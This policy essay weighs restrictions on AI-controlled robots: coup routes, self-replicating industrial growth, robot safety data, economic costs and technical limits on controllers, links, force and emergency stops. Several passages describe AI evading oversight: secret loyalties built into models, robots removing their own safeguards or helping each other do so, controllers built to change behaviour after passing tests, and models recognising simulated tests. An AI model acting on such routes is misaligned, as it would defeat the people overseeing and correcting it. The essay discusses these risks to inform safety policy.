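Robots could also help people seize power, even if the AI controlling them does exactly what it is told. The Forethought report notes that a coup today needs the cooperation of soldiers, who can refuse an illegal order. Robots that fully replaced soldiers would remove that obstacle. A plotter might not need to control the whole army, because some past coups succeeded with just a few battalions that could stop others from intervening.

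Forethought describes four ways this could happen with military robots:

- The military gives one leader too much authority over the robots, so they obey that leader even when an order is illegal.
- An AI developer builds in a secret loyalty to someone outside the chain of command.
- Someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else takes over robots that the military already uses.
- A small group secretly builds a robot force of its own.

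The first three require the military to have deployed autonomous robots widely, but the fourth does not. Forethought also argues that a new ruler could replace striking workers with AI, which would remove much of the leverage discussed above.

All of this depends on AI far more capable than today's. Forethought expects militaries to be cautious about fully autonomous systems, although it fears that a war or an arms race could rush them. Human soldiers are a safeguard because a plotter needs many of them to agree, and any one of them might refuse or warn somebody. A sceptic might call this safeguard unreliable, since soldiers also carried out past coups. CASLA Institute's *The moral hazard of the AI soldier*, which is critical of robot soldiers, concedes that people panic and commit atrocities. But the safeguard doesn't require soldiers to be especially good people.

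Forethought's main recommendations are about who commands the AI. It recommends that militaries buy AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person can direct enough systems to stage a coup. It also recommends that independent experts check AI for secret loyalties and that developers train it to follow the law. These measures seem better suited to preventing a coup than a general ban on robot bodies, because a plotter could do much less with a thousand robots if they answered to many different people.

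A civilian law that exempted the armed forces would leave open the most direct route to taking control, through military robots. It could still cover police robots, private security fleets and factories that might quickly build a private force. Drafters would also need to be careful with licensing. If only the government could own capable robots, it might be harder for an AI to take control by itself but easier for a president to do so.

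### Robots that build robots

Factories can make more machines but not more workers. Binder argues that rich economies consume about four-fifths of what they produce because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. If robots could do all the work, factories could produce their own workforce. Each new robot could help build more factories and robots, and growth would compound.

Binder estimated how fast an economy could grow if it needed no human labour and reinvested everything it made. He used US government tables from 2017 that record what 402 industries buy from one another. Physical output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half its output, output would double about every 20 months. Ten years of annual doubling would multiply output about a thousandfold.

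The start would be slower, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows for better production methods and estimates a maximum growth rate, *g*, of between 1 and 2 per year. With continuous compounding, the doubling time is

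ln 2 ÷ *g*,

which gives about eight months at the lower rate and four at the higher.

These are estimates of what would be physically possible if AI could do all the necessary work, not forecasts that it will. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* acknowledges that most economists, including Daron Acemoglu, expect AI to add a few percentage points of growth at best. Binder replies that such forecasts tend to assume AI will stay much as it is. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) assesses nine counterarguments to very rapid growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation.

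The most important disagreement is about the few tasks that machines still couldn't do. Lee expects machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs, with a person nearby for the rest. Binder thinks this need for people would barely slow the growth of production. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers who had lost their other tasks could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

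Binder's calculation assumes that the workers can do the remaining tasks and are in the right place. In Lee's example of a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at the mine when the machine gets stuck, and an accountant in Ohio who has lost a job to AI would be of little help. Training and moving people would take time, but a few years of retraining would be a modest delay given the growth Binder describes.

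Such growth could weaken human control without any AI rebelling. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival, including weapons. Binder also fears that governments would stop needing their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and could then ignore them, as some rulers with oil wealth already do. Alt and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how to steer an industrial explosion towards what people need.

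A restriction on robots could slow this down, although growth might start without robots. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill describe a first phase in which AI directs human labour, followed by one in which machines can reproduce themselves. They also discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in industrial growth, so a ban that only democracies adopted could leave those democracies behind. If lawmakers want to limit this danger, a requirement to use human workers would be most useful in the factories that make robots and at their main suppliers. A rule about household robots would hardly affect it.

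### Whether a body slows an AI down or protects it

*Embodiment is Not a Hurdle to AGI*, a speculative forum post, argues that a body might make AI safer because it restricts what a mind can sense and adds a delay between thought and action. A person who wants to move a cup is slowed by nerves, muscles and the weight of the cup. Software spread across a network has no such delay, so the post proposes using embodiment as a deliberate safety measure.

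This argument has some merit, because a company can copy a model much faster than it can build a robot, and a robot can be in only one place at a time. For now, though, the software is often the slower part. In Apple's trials, the robot arm spent most of its time waiting for the model. The physical world will become the main constraint only when models reason much faster.

The larger problem is that a body constrains an AI only if it is the AI's only way to act. A general-purpose model that controls a robot from a data centre can still write code, send emails and hire people. The robot adds a slower way to affect the world without removing the faster ones. The post's idea is therefore a better argument for keeping AI off networks than for putting it into robots.

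Alt and colleagues think AI is harder to control when it has a body. If a model in a data centre misbehaves, its operator can switch it off or restore an earlier version. If a fleet of robots misbehaves, people may have to visit many warehouses, hospitals and homes to do the same. A permanent network connection would let operators stop the robots faster but would also create security and privacy risks. Robots might also physically remove their own safeguards, or help each other do so.

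A model running in a data centre can also be hard to shut off, since copies may be running in several data centres and anyone can keep a copy of a downloadable model. A provider can cut off a robot that relies on a cloud model for planning, but a robot that plans on board can keep working until its battery runs out. If other robots maintain the chargers and the power supply, it can recharge and carry on.

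## What restrictions would cost

A law that keeps AI out of machines would also give up any benefits those machines would have brought. The best-documented loss would be driverless cars, which already injure far fewer people than human drivers do. Opponents of restriction also argue that AI-controlled robots could do dangerous jobs, care for elderly and disabled people, and help with economic growth and competition with China, but the evidence for these benefits is weaker.

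### Driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around five US cities by the end of June 2026. It calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (841 fewer), and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone (55 fewer).

Waymo calculates its crash rate by dividing the crashes it must report to the federal road safety regulator by its mileage. For the human rate, it uses police crash records and mileage from the same areas, counting only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets and giving more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. Roughly 32% of injury crashes between human drivers go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. The result is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.67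 for Waymo. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes.

Waymo analysed its own record, but it publishes its data so that others can repeat the analysis, and its methods have passed peer review. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a better reason for confidence. It reports a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers. The researchers removed duplicate reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

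Even this study relied on mileage that Waymo supplied voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so their crash rates are unknown. The institute's president, David Harkey, concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but thinks current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Driverless cars often have no one inside to be hurt, which complicates the comparison. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found from federal crash reports that about half of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones. The driverless rate was 44% when the car had a passenger, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. These rates are per crash, so they can't simply be subtracted from Waymo's 82%, which is per mile. Waymo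 also points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments were 82% less common too.

Critics also mention errors that a human driver wouldn't make, such as one at a scene where police had drawn their guns. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that we should compare how often the cars do something dangerous that people wouldn't with how often they avoid something dangerous that people would do. That is the right comparison, at least for the roads in the data. Waymo's figures leave out freeways, from which California barred the company's driverless cars in November 2026, and don't yet report deaths separately.

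If people had to drive those miles instead, there would be about three more injury crashes per million miles. Waiting for better technology can also lead to more deaths. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing driverless cars once they were slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

The same reasoning could apply to any robot that does a dangerous job slightly better than a person, but someone would first have to show that the robot is better. Police records provide a human crash rate for comparison, but there is no similar baseline for lifting a patient or cooking near a child. Alt and colleagues add that a safe car mostly avoids touching things, whereas most physical tasks require contact. Waymo's record is therefore strong evidence against banning AI from cars, but it does little to show that a humanoid would be safe in a kitchen.

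### Dangerous jobs

In 2024, 5,070 people in the United States died from injuries at work, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries Summary, 2024* (2026). Of these, 1,391 were drivers and others who move goods or people, and 1,032 were construction and extraction workers. The National Safety Council's *Work Safety Introduction* estimates that another 3.95 million work injuries needed medical attention, and that work injuries cost a total of $181.4 billion.

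Robots couldn't prevent all of these deaths, since more than a fifth came from violence or from drug and alcohol overdoses. But 844 came from falls, slips and trips, and 1,937 from transport incidents. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor could prevent few of these. A machine that replaced a roofer would have to climb and use tools, so the robots that could save the most workers are the mobile and dexterous ones that advocates of restriction fear most.

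The evidence on whether robots have made work safer so far is mixed, and it comes mostly from factories:

- In Europe, the growth of robot use between 2011 and 2019 went with a 4.3% lower rate of fatal accidents and a 3.2% lower rate of injuries. The economist Jelena Reljic and two colleagues report this in *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?*, an article on the robot industry federation's website. The benefit appeared only in high-tech industries, although most injuries happen in low-tech ones. It was also absent in countries where workers have little say in how companies introduce the machines.
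- In the United States, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial robots, Workers’ safety, and health*, found that a typical difference in robot exposure between areas (one standard deviation) meant about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers.
- In Norway, Umblijs and Østbakken (2025), in *Sick of Robots*, found that sick leave lasted about 1.7 days longer after companies brought in robots, and about five days longer for manual workers with routine tasks.
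- In China, *Industrial robots and worker health in China* found that manufacturing workers' health was worse where robots were more common.

These studies can't all be measuring the same thing. A robot may take over the heavy lifting and leave a person repeating one small movement all day, which would reduce accidents but increase back and shoulder problems. Most of the robots were probably scripted, so even a ban on all AI control would leave many of their benefits in place. But it would remove the chance to extend those benefits to roofs, roads and mines, where scripts don't work.

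### Care at home and missing workers

Perlo and colleagues note that self-driving cars already help people with mobility impairments get around, and that robots are starting to work in homes for the elderly. Future machines could also fill farming and manufacturing jobs as working-age populations shrink. Alt and colleagues expect robots to give elderly and disabled people more independence.

These benefits are plausible, but nobody has measured them as carefully as Waymo's crashes. Someone who can't dress or cook without help might gain more from a capable robot than almost anyone else. Today's general-purpose models can't reliably do the laundry, though, so a ban would take little help away from that person this year. Most of the loss would come later, and a ten-year delay would be much worse for an 85-year-old than for a 40-year-old.

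Care is also the hardest benefit to keep while removing the danger. A robot that helps someone out of the bath has to be strong, mobile and good with its hands, and work right next to a frail person. A ban on that combination of capabilities would rule out care robots along with dangerous ones, unless the law exempted care robots.

### Why the cost could rise as AI improves

Producing more houses or food takes physical work as well as better software. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into intellectual and physical work, each of which needs the other. AI can expand intellectual work very quickly, but adding machines and workers takes much longer. If physical work stays fixed, more AI eventually adds almost nothing to output. Marinescu told Penn Today that wages and output then "hit a strict plateau".

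A simple formula, which isn't the researchers' own, shows how this affects the cost of restricting robots. Let *I* be the amount of intellectual work, *P* the amount of physical work, and output

*Y* = 2*IP* ÷ (*I* + *P*).

Suppose robots would double *P* from 1 to 2, and a ban keeps it at 1.

| Intellectual work | Output with the ban | Output with robots | Share lost to the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
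| 1 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 25% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.33 | 45% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 3.92 | 49% |

The ban reduces output by a quarter at first and by about half once AI has made intellectual work plentiful. The exact numbers vary with the formula, but the loss grows as long as intellectual and physical work depend on each other. A restriction that seems cheap when legislators pass it could become very expensive, and the pressure to repeal it would grow.

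This measures only how much the economy produces. It leaves out who gets the money and the dangers of very fast growth that restrictions might be meant to prevent.

### Displaced workers and fleet owners

Some people want restrictions for economic reasons. Perlo and colleagues warn that AI-controlled robots could replace much physical labour, and eventually perhaps all of it. Evidence on industrial robots gives some support to both sides of the argument over restrictions. Brookings' *Keeping workers safe in the automation revolution* cites studies in which robots hurt the job prospects of the workers most exposed to them, and others in which robots raised productivity and growth. Both findings can be true if the gains are spread widely and the losses fall on a few towns.

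The losses may go beyond wages. Gihleb and colleagues found that drug- or alcohol-related deaths and mental health problems rose in US areas with more robots, while workplace injuries fell. In Germany, they found no significant effect on mental health, and workers had less physically demanding jobs and fewer disabilities. This suggests a country's institutions, such as its support for people who lose their jobs, might matter as much as the number of robots, although the two analyses used different data and methods.

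Banning robots might not protect workers as supporters hope. In Kording and Marinescu's model, AI gets cheaper much faster than machinery, so it takes over intellectual tasks first and pushes people towards physical ones. A ban could prolong this shift. An accountant who lost a job to AI might end up packing boxes on instructions from software in an earpiece. Alt and colleagues call people in this position "reverse centaurs", because a machine directs the work and a human carries it out. They say this already happens in modern warehouses, and they expect it to become more common if robots do most physical work and people do only what the machines can't.

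Such jobs wouldn't necessarily be badly paid. If physical work is the scarce input, employers should be willing to pay more for it. But people leaving office jobs would compete for the same work. In the model's baseline simulation, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A new economic model of AI and automation* (2026), wages first rise and then fall as automation spreads. Stull (2025), in *How might AI shape the future of work?*, adds that once automation is widespread, further growth in AI raises wages again. These model results give no firm basis for expecting a ban to keep pay high.

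A separate worry is that ownership of robots could become concentrated. Alt and colleagues argue that robot fleets need factories, supply chains and repair networks as well as computing power, which favours a few very large companies. Those companies might then keep most of what the robots produce. Perlo and colleagues imagine a rich businesswoman who buys a fleet of humanoids while people with less money have to rent theirs. Concentrated ownership could also give the owners political power, as described in the discussion of coups.

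Restricting AI control of robots would help keep a few owners from gaining too much wealth and power only if it stopped large fleets from forming. Expensive licences could help large fleets form, because a giant company can afford a compliance department and a small one may not be able to. Taxes on the owners, or shares in the fleets for the public, would address the problem more directly and let people keep the benefits of the robots. But a government has to adopt such policies before the owners become powerful enough to block them, so a temporary limit on fleet size might be worth some lost output.

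### Competition with China

China's government has made embodied AI a national priority. The annual Government Work Report named it in March 2025 as a tool for building the industries of the future, according to *Embodied AI: China's Big Bet on Smart Robots* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The Communist Party's Central Committee later recommended it as a driver of growth in the next five-year plan. Local governments are providing much of the money. The city of Beijing has set up a 15-year, 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) fund for AI and robotics, and Shanghai has started a 560 million yuan (about $77 million) fund for embodied AI.

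China's leaders hope that robots will revive a slow economy, take over hazardous jobs and help care for an ageing population. They also have military aims. If China became the world's main supplier of robots, other countries could come to depend on it for many kinds of physical work. Vermeer and colleagues fear that this would weaken American industry and expose the United States to spying and sabotage. They suggest that the country consider ways to defend its own robot makers.

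The argument against restriction is that if the United States limits robots and China doesn't, Chinese companies will build more of them, learn more from using them and sell them more cheaply. Americans would then have to buy Chinese robots or do without.

But China's success isn't certain. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer report that it has limited access to advanced AI chips and imports many of its force sensors. Many local governments are deep in debt and may pay for the same work several times over. Local rivalry also wasted a great deal of money on electric cars, though it produced a world-leading industry.

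The competition argument is strongest against a ban on AI in factories, because cheaper manufacturing affects nearly everything else a country makes. It is much weaker against security requirements, which would also apply to imported robots and might keep out the least secure ones. A government can also restrict Chinese robots directly, as some US measures aim to do, without restricting its own companies. Alt and colleagues see the race itself as a danger because it rewards companies and countries for using robots before they are safe.

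The Foundation for American Innovation (2026) thinks American law is already too restrictive. In announcing a project on physical AI, it argues that the best uses of robots are still only ideas, and that many surprising things in the physical world are unlawful because existing rules protect the status quo. It says these rules also make it harder to build the factories that would produce the robots. It concedes that many of the rules exist for good reasons, so it doesn't propose simply abolishing them, and its project includes work on liability and cybersecurity.

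Alt and colleagues, who want much more work on safety, give an example that supports part of this. Current safety standards aim to prevent forceful collisions, so most tasks that involve contact need a fence or similar equipment. That keeps people and robots from working together flexibly, but does nothing about a robot that does the wrong thing without much force.

The foundation is right that nobody sees what is lost when an invention never happens. But that objection applies to any rule, so it doesn't help a legislator decide which rules to drop. It is a good reason to check whether an existing rule already covers a problem, and how well, before adding another.

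### Whether AI needs a body to learn

According to the embodiment hypothesis, some mental abilities, such as an intuitive grasp of physics, are easier to learn by acting in the world than by reading about it. A child, for example, learns that cups fall by pushing them off tables. Alt and colleagues suggest that if the hypothesis is true, training models on large amounts of physical experience could cause a sudden jump in their abilities, including on tasks unrelated to robots.

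Sexton notes in *Are Robots the New Chatbots?* (2025) that some people consider embodied AI a prerequisite for artificial general intelligence. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer describe similar views in China. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, for example, argues that language models have laid the foundation but that AI must interact with the physical world to match the full range of human abilities.

If the hypothesis is right, a limit on robots would slow AI development in general. People who hope AI will soon cure diseases would see this as another drawback, while those who think AI is advancing faster than people can make it safe would see it as a benefit, perhaps the limit's largest.

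Recent results give some reason to doubt the strong version of the hypothesis. Claude Opus 5.5 beat specialised models on a real robot arm, and earlier Claude models seem to have improved at controlling robots mainly because they became more capable overall. So far, ability seems to have transferred from text and images to robotics at least as readily as in the other direction. The weaker claim, that physical experience makes some learning more efficient, could still be true.

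A limit might not cut off that experience, because developers could still train models on simulated bodies, on videos and on a few robots in a laboratory. They would lose data from millions of machines at work in homes and factories. That loss might matter a lot for robotics but very little for AI that writes software, so slowing AI in general is a poor main reason for restricting robots.

### The cost at each degree of restriction

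The table applies these arguments to the four degrees of restriction. The entries are judgements, since nobody has estimated the cost of each degree.

| Restriction | Main losses now | Possible losses later |
|---|---|---|
| No AI control of machinery | Driverless cars and their safety record, self-steering warehouse carts, AI-run industrial plants | Nearly all the benefits above |
| No very capable AI in controllers | Some automated laboratories, research, and robots that use a general-purpose model to plan | Flexible help at home and much of the growth in physical work |
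| Bans on certain combinations of capabilities | Very little | Care robots and general-purpose humanoids, if the ban covers them |
| Conditions on use | Testing and security costs, and some delay | Fewer small companies, if the requirements are expensive |

A total ban would lose by far the most benefits today, mainly because it would cover self-driving cars. It would give up their large and well-measured reduction in injuries to prevent dangers that mostly come from other machines. The second degree would lose much less for now, because it would probably spare Waymo's cars, whose software is built for driving, and most specialised factory robots. But if general-purpose models replace specialised ones, as the recent tests with robot arms suggest they might, the second degree could eventually lose nearly as much as the first.

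What people would lose under the third degree depends on which combinations the law bans. Civilians would lose almost nothing if it kept weapons off very capable robots. Banning every strong, mobile, dexterous robot with a very capable model would eventually rule out the machines that could most help builders and people who need care.

Conditions on use are generally the least burdensome restrictions, and some would bring benefits that outweigh the burden. Requiring every driverless car company to publish its mileage would cost little and would let researchers check the other companies as the insurers' institute checked Waymo. Requiring years of trials before any sale would be closer to a ban. If the robot were safer than the worker it would replace, people would keep suffering injuries during the trials that it could have prevented.

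## Limits that could be placed on robots and their controllers

Conditions on use range from simple ones, such as a speed limit, to ambitious ones, such as a rule about which AI may run a robot's controller. Vermeer and colleagues give nine examples for mobile robots such as self-driving cars and drones. They warn that each measure would involve practical problems and trade-offs, and don't present the list as a draft law.

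| Group | Measure | Harm it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | No artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the software that controls a robot | Robots that disobey or do forbidden things |
| Controller | No AGI may build or download a controller without a person's direct authorisation and supervision | AI that reprograms robots |
| Communications | No wireless reception except from authorised sources | Hijacking while the robot works |
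| Communications | A secure wireless link for authorised human controllers | Harm from robots that malfunction, stray near hazards or fall to a hijacker |
| Communications | Software updates only at rest and by wire, at authorised charging stations | Malicious updates, and glitches in the middle of a job |
| Physical power | Limits on speed, range of motion and torque | Injuries and broken objects |
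| Signals | Receivers for keep-away signals | Collisions, and damage to places such as oil refineries |
| Signals | Safe-shutdown modes and receivers | A faulty robot that stops or crashes in a dangerous place |
| Signals | A beacon that announces location and status | Uncertainty about whether an approaching robot is harmless |

### Which AI may run the controller

The controller ban would keep AGI out of the operating systems of mobile robots. A robot would instead run narrow AI specialised for navigation and its own task. It could still find a new route around an obstacle, but it couldn't plan anything far outside its job. This would protect people from a controller with aims of its own, and would limit what a hijacker could do with the robot.

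Suppose a humanoid has only ordinary software for walking and grasping, and a general-purpose model in a data centre receives its camera feed and sends it commands such as "pick up the large plate". No general-purpose model runs in the robot's operating system, so the robot complies with the ban if it is read literally. If Isola is right about robot-use agents, many robots could soon work this way, so this gap is serious. The ban would have to cover any model that chooses the robot's actions, wherever the model runs.

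The limit on wireless reception would close part of the gap. If a robot may take radio commands only from an authorised person, a model in a data centre can't direct it. But that person could pass on the model's commands or give it the password. A capable model that runs on the robot's own computer needs no radio link, but the controller ban applies to it directly. The two measures therefore work much better together.

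A narrow controller written by a very capable model is a harder case. Vermeer and colleagues would let AGI generate narrow controllers, as long as a person directly authorises and supervises the work. The protection depends on how well that person understands the result. An engineer can read a short program line by line but would have to rely on tests for a large neural network, which nobody can read that way. A controller designed to change its behaviour after a certain date could pass all of those tests.

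The rule would also need to define "controller". The notes and code that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in Apple's tests aren't obviously a controller, but they gave weaker models a good deal of its skill.

### Telling a general model from a narrow one

AGI means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. A literal ban on AGI would therefore cover a model only after someone showed that it could do all such tasks, and its maker could avoid the ban by finding one that it fails. A regulator would need a lower threshold and a way to test whether a model meets it.

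A ban could apply to models according to how developers trained them, but most vision-language-action models build on a general one. Alt and colleagues report that 97.6% of the training examples for π0.5, a robot-control model, were such things as data from different robots, web images and hand-written labels for parts of tasks. They call π0.5 a "generalist" model, but in Apple's comparison it was one of the specialised models that Opus 5.5 beat. Both descriptions are reasonable, because π0.5 can work in kitchens it has never seen but can't do everything a chatbot can. If any general training counted, the ban would cover most of the robot models that developers now regard as specialised.

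Testing the model on unrelated jobs, such as writing a program or controlling a different machine, fits the ban's purpose better. But a model that outputs only joint movements can't answer an exam question, whatever it learned in training. Scores also depend heavily on the surrounding software, as they did in Apple's tests. Alt and colleagues expect that advanced models will learn to recognise simulated tests, and realistic tests in the physical world are expensive.

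A regulator could instead limit the commands that a controller accepts. An inspector can check that a kitchen robot accepts only forty commands, all related to dishes, without knowing how the model directing it was trained. The limit would make the robot less useful, and the check wouldn't reveal what kind of model chooses among the commands. But the check is the easiest of these tests to carry out, and the limit restricts what a hijacker or a misbehaving model can make the robot do.

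A regulator's best option is probably to presume that a model is general if it passes tests on a set of unrelated tasks, and let the maker argue otherwise. Some borderline decisions would be wrong, so the ban shouldn't be the only protection.

### Wireless links and updates

Restricting wireless reception would remove one of the easiest ways to hijack a robot. Vermeer and colleagues make an exception for an encrypted channel to an authorised human controller or "overwatch authority", which could steer a robot away from danger much as air traffic control directs pilots.

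The wording of that exception matters. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a Siemens work cell in which a Unitree G1 humanoid picks up and drops small cubes. If someone walks through a curtain of light beams, a safety computer sends the robot a stop command over Wi-Fi. No person sends that command, so a rule that allowed only human controllers would forbid a useful safety device.

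A secure link also doesn't help if the wrong person gets access to it. The weakness in the DJI vacuums was in how the company's servers granted permission, so stronger encryption between server and vacuum would not have fixed it. Supervision would also take many people. If one operator could supervise 100 robots, a fleet of 100,000 would need 1,000 operators on every shift.

Wired-only updates conflict with the need to fix security flaws quickly. Vermeer and colleagues argue that charging stations would deliver urgent fixes as well as routine ones. That is plausible for a robot that charges every night, but a robot in storage would miss the update, and a hijacked one might never return to its charger. Meanwhile, attackers could study the fix to identify the flaw.

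A wired connection also doesn't protect robots if someone breaks into the maker's update server, because the charging stations will deliver the malicious software to the whole fleet. Makers could reduce the damage by updating a few hundred robots first and watching for problems, but the others would remain exposed to the flaw the update was meant to fix while they waited.

One compromise would be to allow wireless messages that only take abilities away, such as by turning off a faulty feature or stopping the robot, while still requiring a wired connection for new code. An attacker who stole the key could then disable robots but not direct them. That could still be serious for someone who depends on a care robot, but it is much better than letting an attacker give the robot orders. Makers could also keep fixing flaws on their own servers, as SharkNinja did, since those fixes install nothing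 on the robot.

### Speed, reach and force

Physical limits have a big advantage over the controller ban, because they apply whichever model is in charge. The energy of a moving robot is

*E* = ½*mv*²,

where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. Doubling the speed therefore quadruples the energy.

| Robot | Speed (metres per second) | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kg robot vacuum | 0.3 | 0.2 |
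| 70 kg humanoid | 0.3 | 3 |
| 70 kg humanoid | 1.5 | 79 |
| 70 kg humanoid | 3 | 315 |

At an ordinary walking pace of 1.5 metres per second, a 70 kg humanoid carries more than 400 times as much kinetic energy as the vacuum. That weight is fairly typical, since the engineering association IEEE (2025) puts the average at 66 kg. In a collision, only some of this energy goes into the person, and how much depends on which parts of the robot and the person can move out of the way. Still, the difference in energy is why a speed limit is worth having for a humanoid and hardly matters for a vacuum.

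Vermeer and colleagues suggest lower speeds for gardening and housekeeping robots, and a limited range of motion and grip strength for robots that lift elderly people. The limit on grip could prevent pinching, but the robot would still need strong arms, because supporting half the weight of a 70 kg person takes about 340 newtons of force.

Limiting a robot's speed or force with a smaller motor or a different gear ratio is safer than setting a maximum in the control software, because an attacker or a bad update might raise that maximum.

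### What a speed limit misses

Safety standards limit force and pressure for contact with blunt objects. For sharper objects, they advise avoiding edges and corners (Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*). That advice doesn't help when a robot needs a sharp tool, such as a knife for chopping vegetables.

In *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested how little energy it takes to cut skin by swinging metal shapes into pigs' feet, as stand-ins for human hands, in 1,080 experiments. In glancing blows, they saw no cuts or grazes below 0.78 joules for a sharp edge, 1.10 joules for a thin metal sheet and 2.68 joules for a wedge. Straight-on blows caused injuries at less than half the energy. The value for the sharp edge is uncertain because some cuts occurred even at the gentlest settings, and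 human skin is unlikely to be tougher than a pig's.

Rearranging the energy formula gives a rough speed limit for a robot with a sharp edge in its hand:

*v* = √(2*E* ÷ *m*).

If the robot hits someone with its full 70 kg, it has to be moving at less than 0.15 metres per second to stay below 0.78 joules. At that speed it would take at least 20 seconds to cross a three-metre kitchen. If only a light arm is moving, the limit is much higher. The 2024 study found a pose in which a robot arm with a screwdriver hit with an effective mass of 1.5 kg, which would allow about 1 metre per second. A single speed limit in a statute would be either far too strict or far too loose, depending on what the robot holds and how it stands.

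Even a very slow robot can stab someone, because its motors keep pushing after contact. In *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2011) had a robot push a kitchen knife into a block of silicone at 0.25 metres per second, the speed then recommended for robots working beside people. When the robot did not react to the collision, the knife went in 35 millimetres and the force reached 220 newtons, well below the force needed to lift a person.

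A robot can avoid much of this harm by stopping when it detects resistance. A knife entering soft tissue meets resistance more gradually than a metal arm hitting bone, which gives the robot more time to react. But a robot chopping an onion has to push through resistance, so it must also be able to tell the onion from a finger.

Other harms involve neither speed nor force. *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, points out that pouring hot water into a mug is fine but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. The robot's movement could be identical either way. Physical limits reduce the damage from many mistakes, but a robot needs judgement to tell a mug from a hand, and banning the most capable controllers might make that judgement worse.

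### Why cutting the power can make a robot fall

For most machines, the emergency stop cuts the power, and engineers can calculate how reliable it is. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens design in which two monitored switches disconnect the motors, with about 1.5 dangerous failures expected per billion hours.

A two-legged robot stays up only because its software keeps correcting its balance. IEEE warns that the robot may topple even with all its joints braked, because it may lock in an unstable pose. Four-legged robots can be a hazard too. Rainbow Robotics warns in a manual that the legs of its RBQ robot don't lock when the power goes off, so it may slide or roll on slopes, stairs or slippery floors.

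A speed limit does not protect people from a falling robot. If the centre of mass of a 70 kg humanoid drops by 0.7 metres, the fall releases about 480 joules, which is more than the robot's kinetic energy when it runs at 3 metres per second. IEEE mentions pets, toddlers and elderly people among those a falling robot might trap.

To stop safely, such a robot therefore has to slow down, get its feet into a stable position and keep balancing. If one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step first, and braking too hard can cause a fall. It also needs power and working software for as long as it stands, so a good rule would require it to lower itself to the ground before the battery runs out.

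Ding and colleagues tested what happens when their humanoid loses contact with the safety computer. They broke the connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. This is encouraging, but twelve trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 22%, with 95% confidence. The researchers don't claim to have certified the robot. They could use established methods to assess everything up to the stop command, but nobody knows how often the balancing software fails.

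Slow stops also take up space. From the broken light beam to the standstill, the worst case was about 1.1 seconds. The standard formula for placing a light curtain assumes that a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, so it requires a gap of at least

1.6 × 1.1 ≈ 1.8 metres,

plus a margin, and more if the robot is walking towards the person. Few kitchens have that much room to spare.

A robot can't always stop safely. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) call a robot's state "safely stoppable" if a backup controller is likely enough to bring it to a stable standing pose without a fall or a forbidden collision. They ran the backup controller from many simulated states and trained a neural network to predict where it would succeed. The network can then stop the robot before it reaches a state where the backup controller would probably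 fail. The researchers also ran the network on a real G1 robot. Ding and colleagues consider this useful but note that a learned prediction can't give certifiers the guarantee they want.

According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the company once gave its humanoid robot, Digit, an external safety controller, and the robot fell when communication failed. The company then put a separate safety computer on board, which can take over if the main software fails, and made Digit come to a controlled stop before the power goes off. Agility still keeps its deployed robots behind barriers, but it wants its next model to share space with people.

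Requiring every robot to have a button that cuts all power would therefore make some humanoids more dangerous. A better law would require a controlled stop that works without the main control software or a network connection. ISO, the international standards body, is drafting a safety standard for self-balancing robots, but it covers only industrial workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. According to Novanta, a supplier involved in the work, the project began in July 2025 and should take three years.

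### Stopping robots in people's homes

Vermeer and colleagues want a faulty robot to choose its stopping place by a fixed order of priorities: avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, then go somewhere safe to wait for repair. A ground robot can often stop where it is, but a drone needs somewhere to land or, failing that, somewhere to crash without killing anyone.

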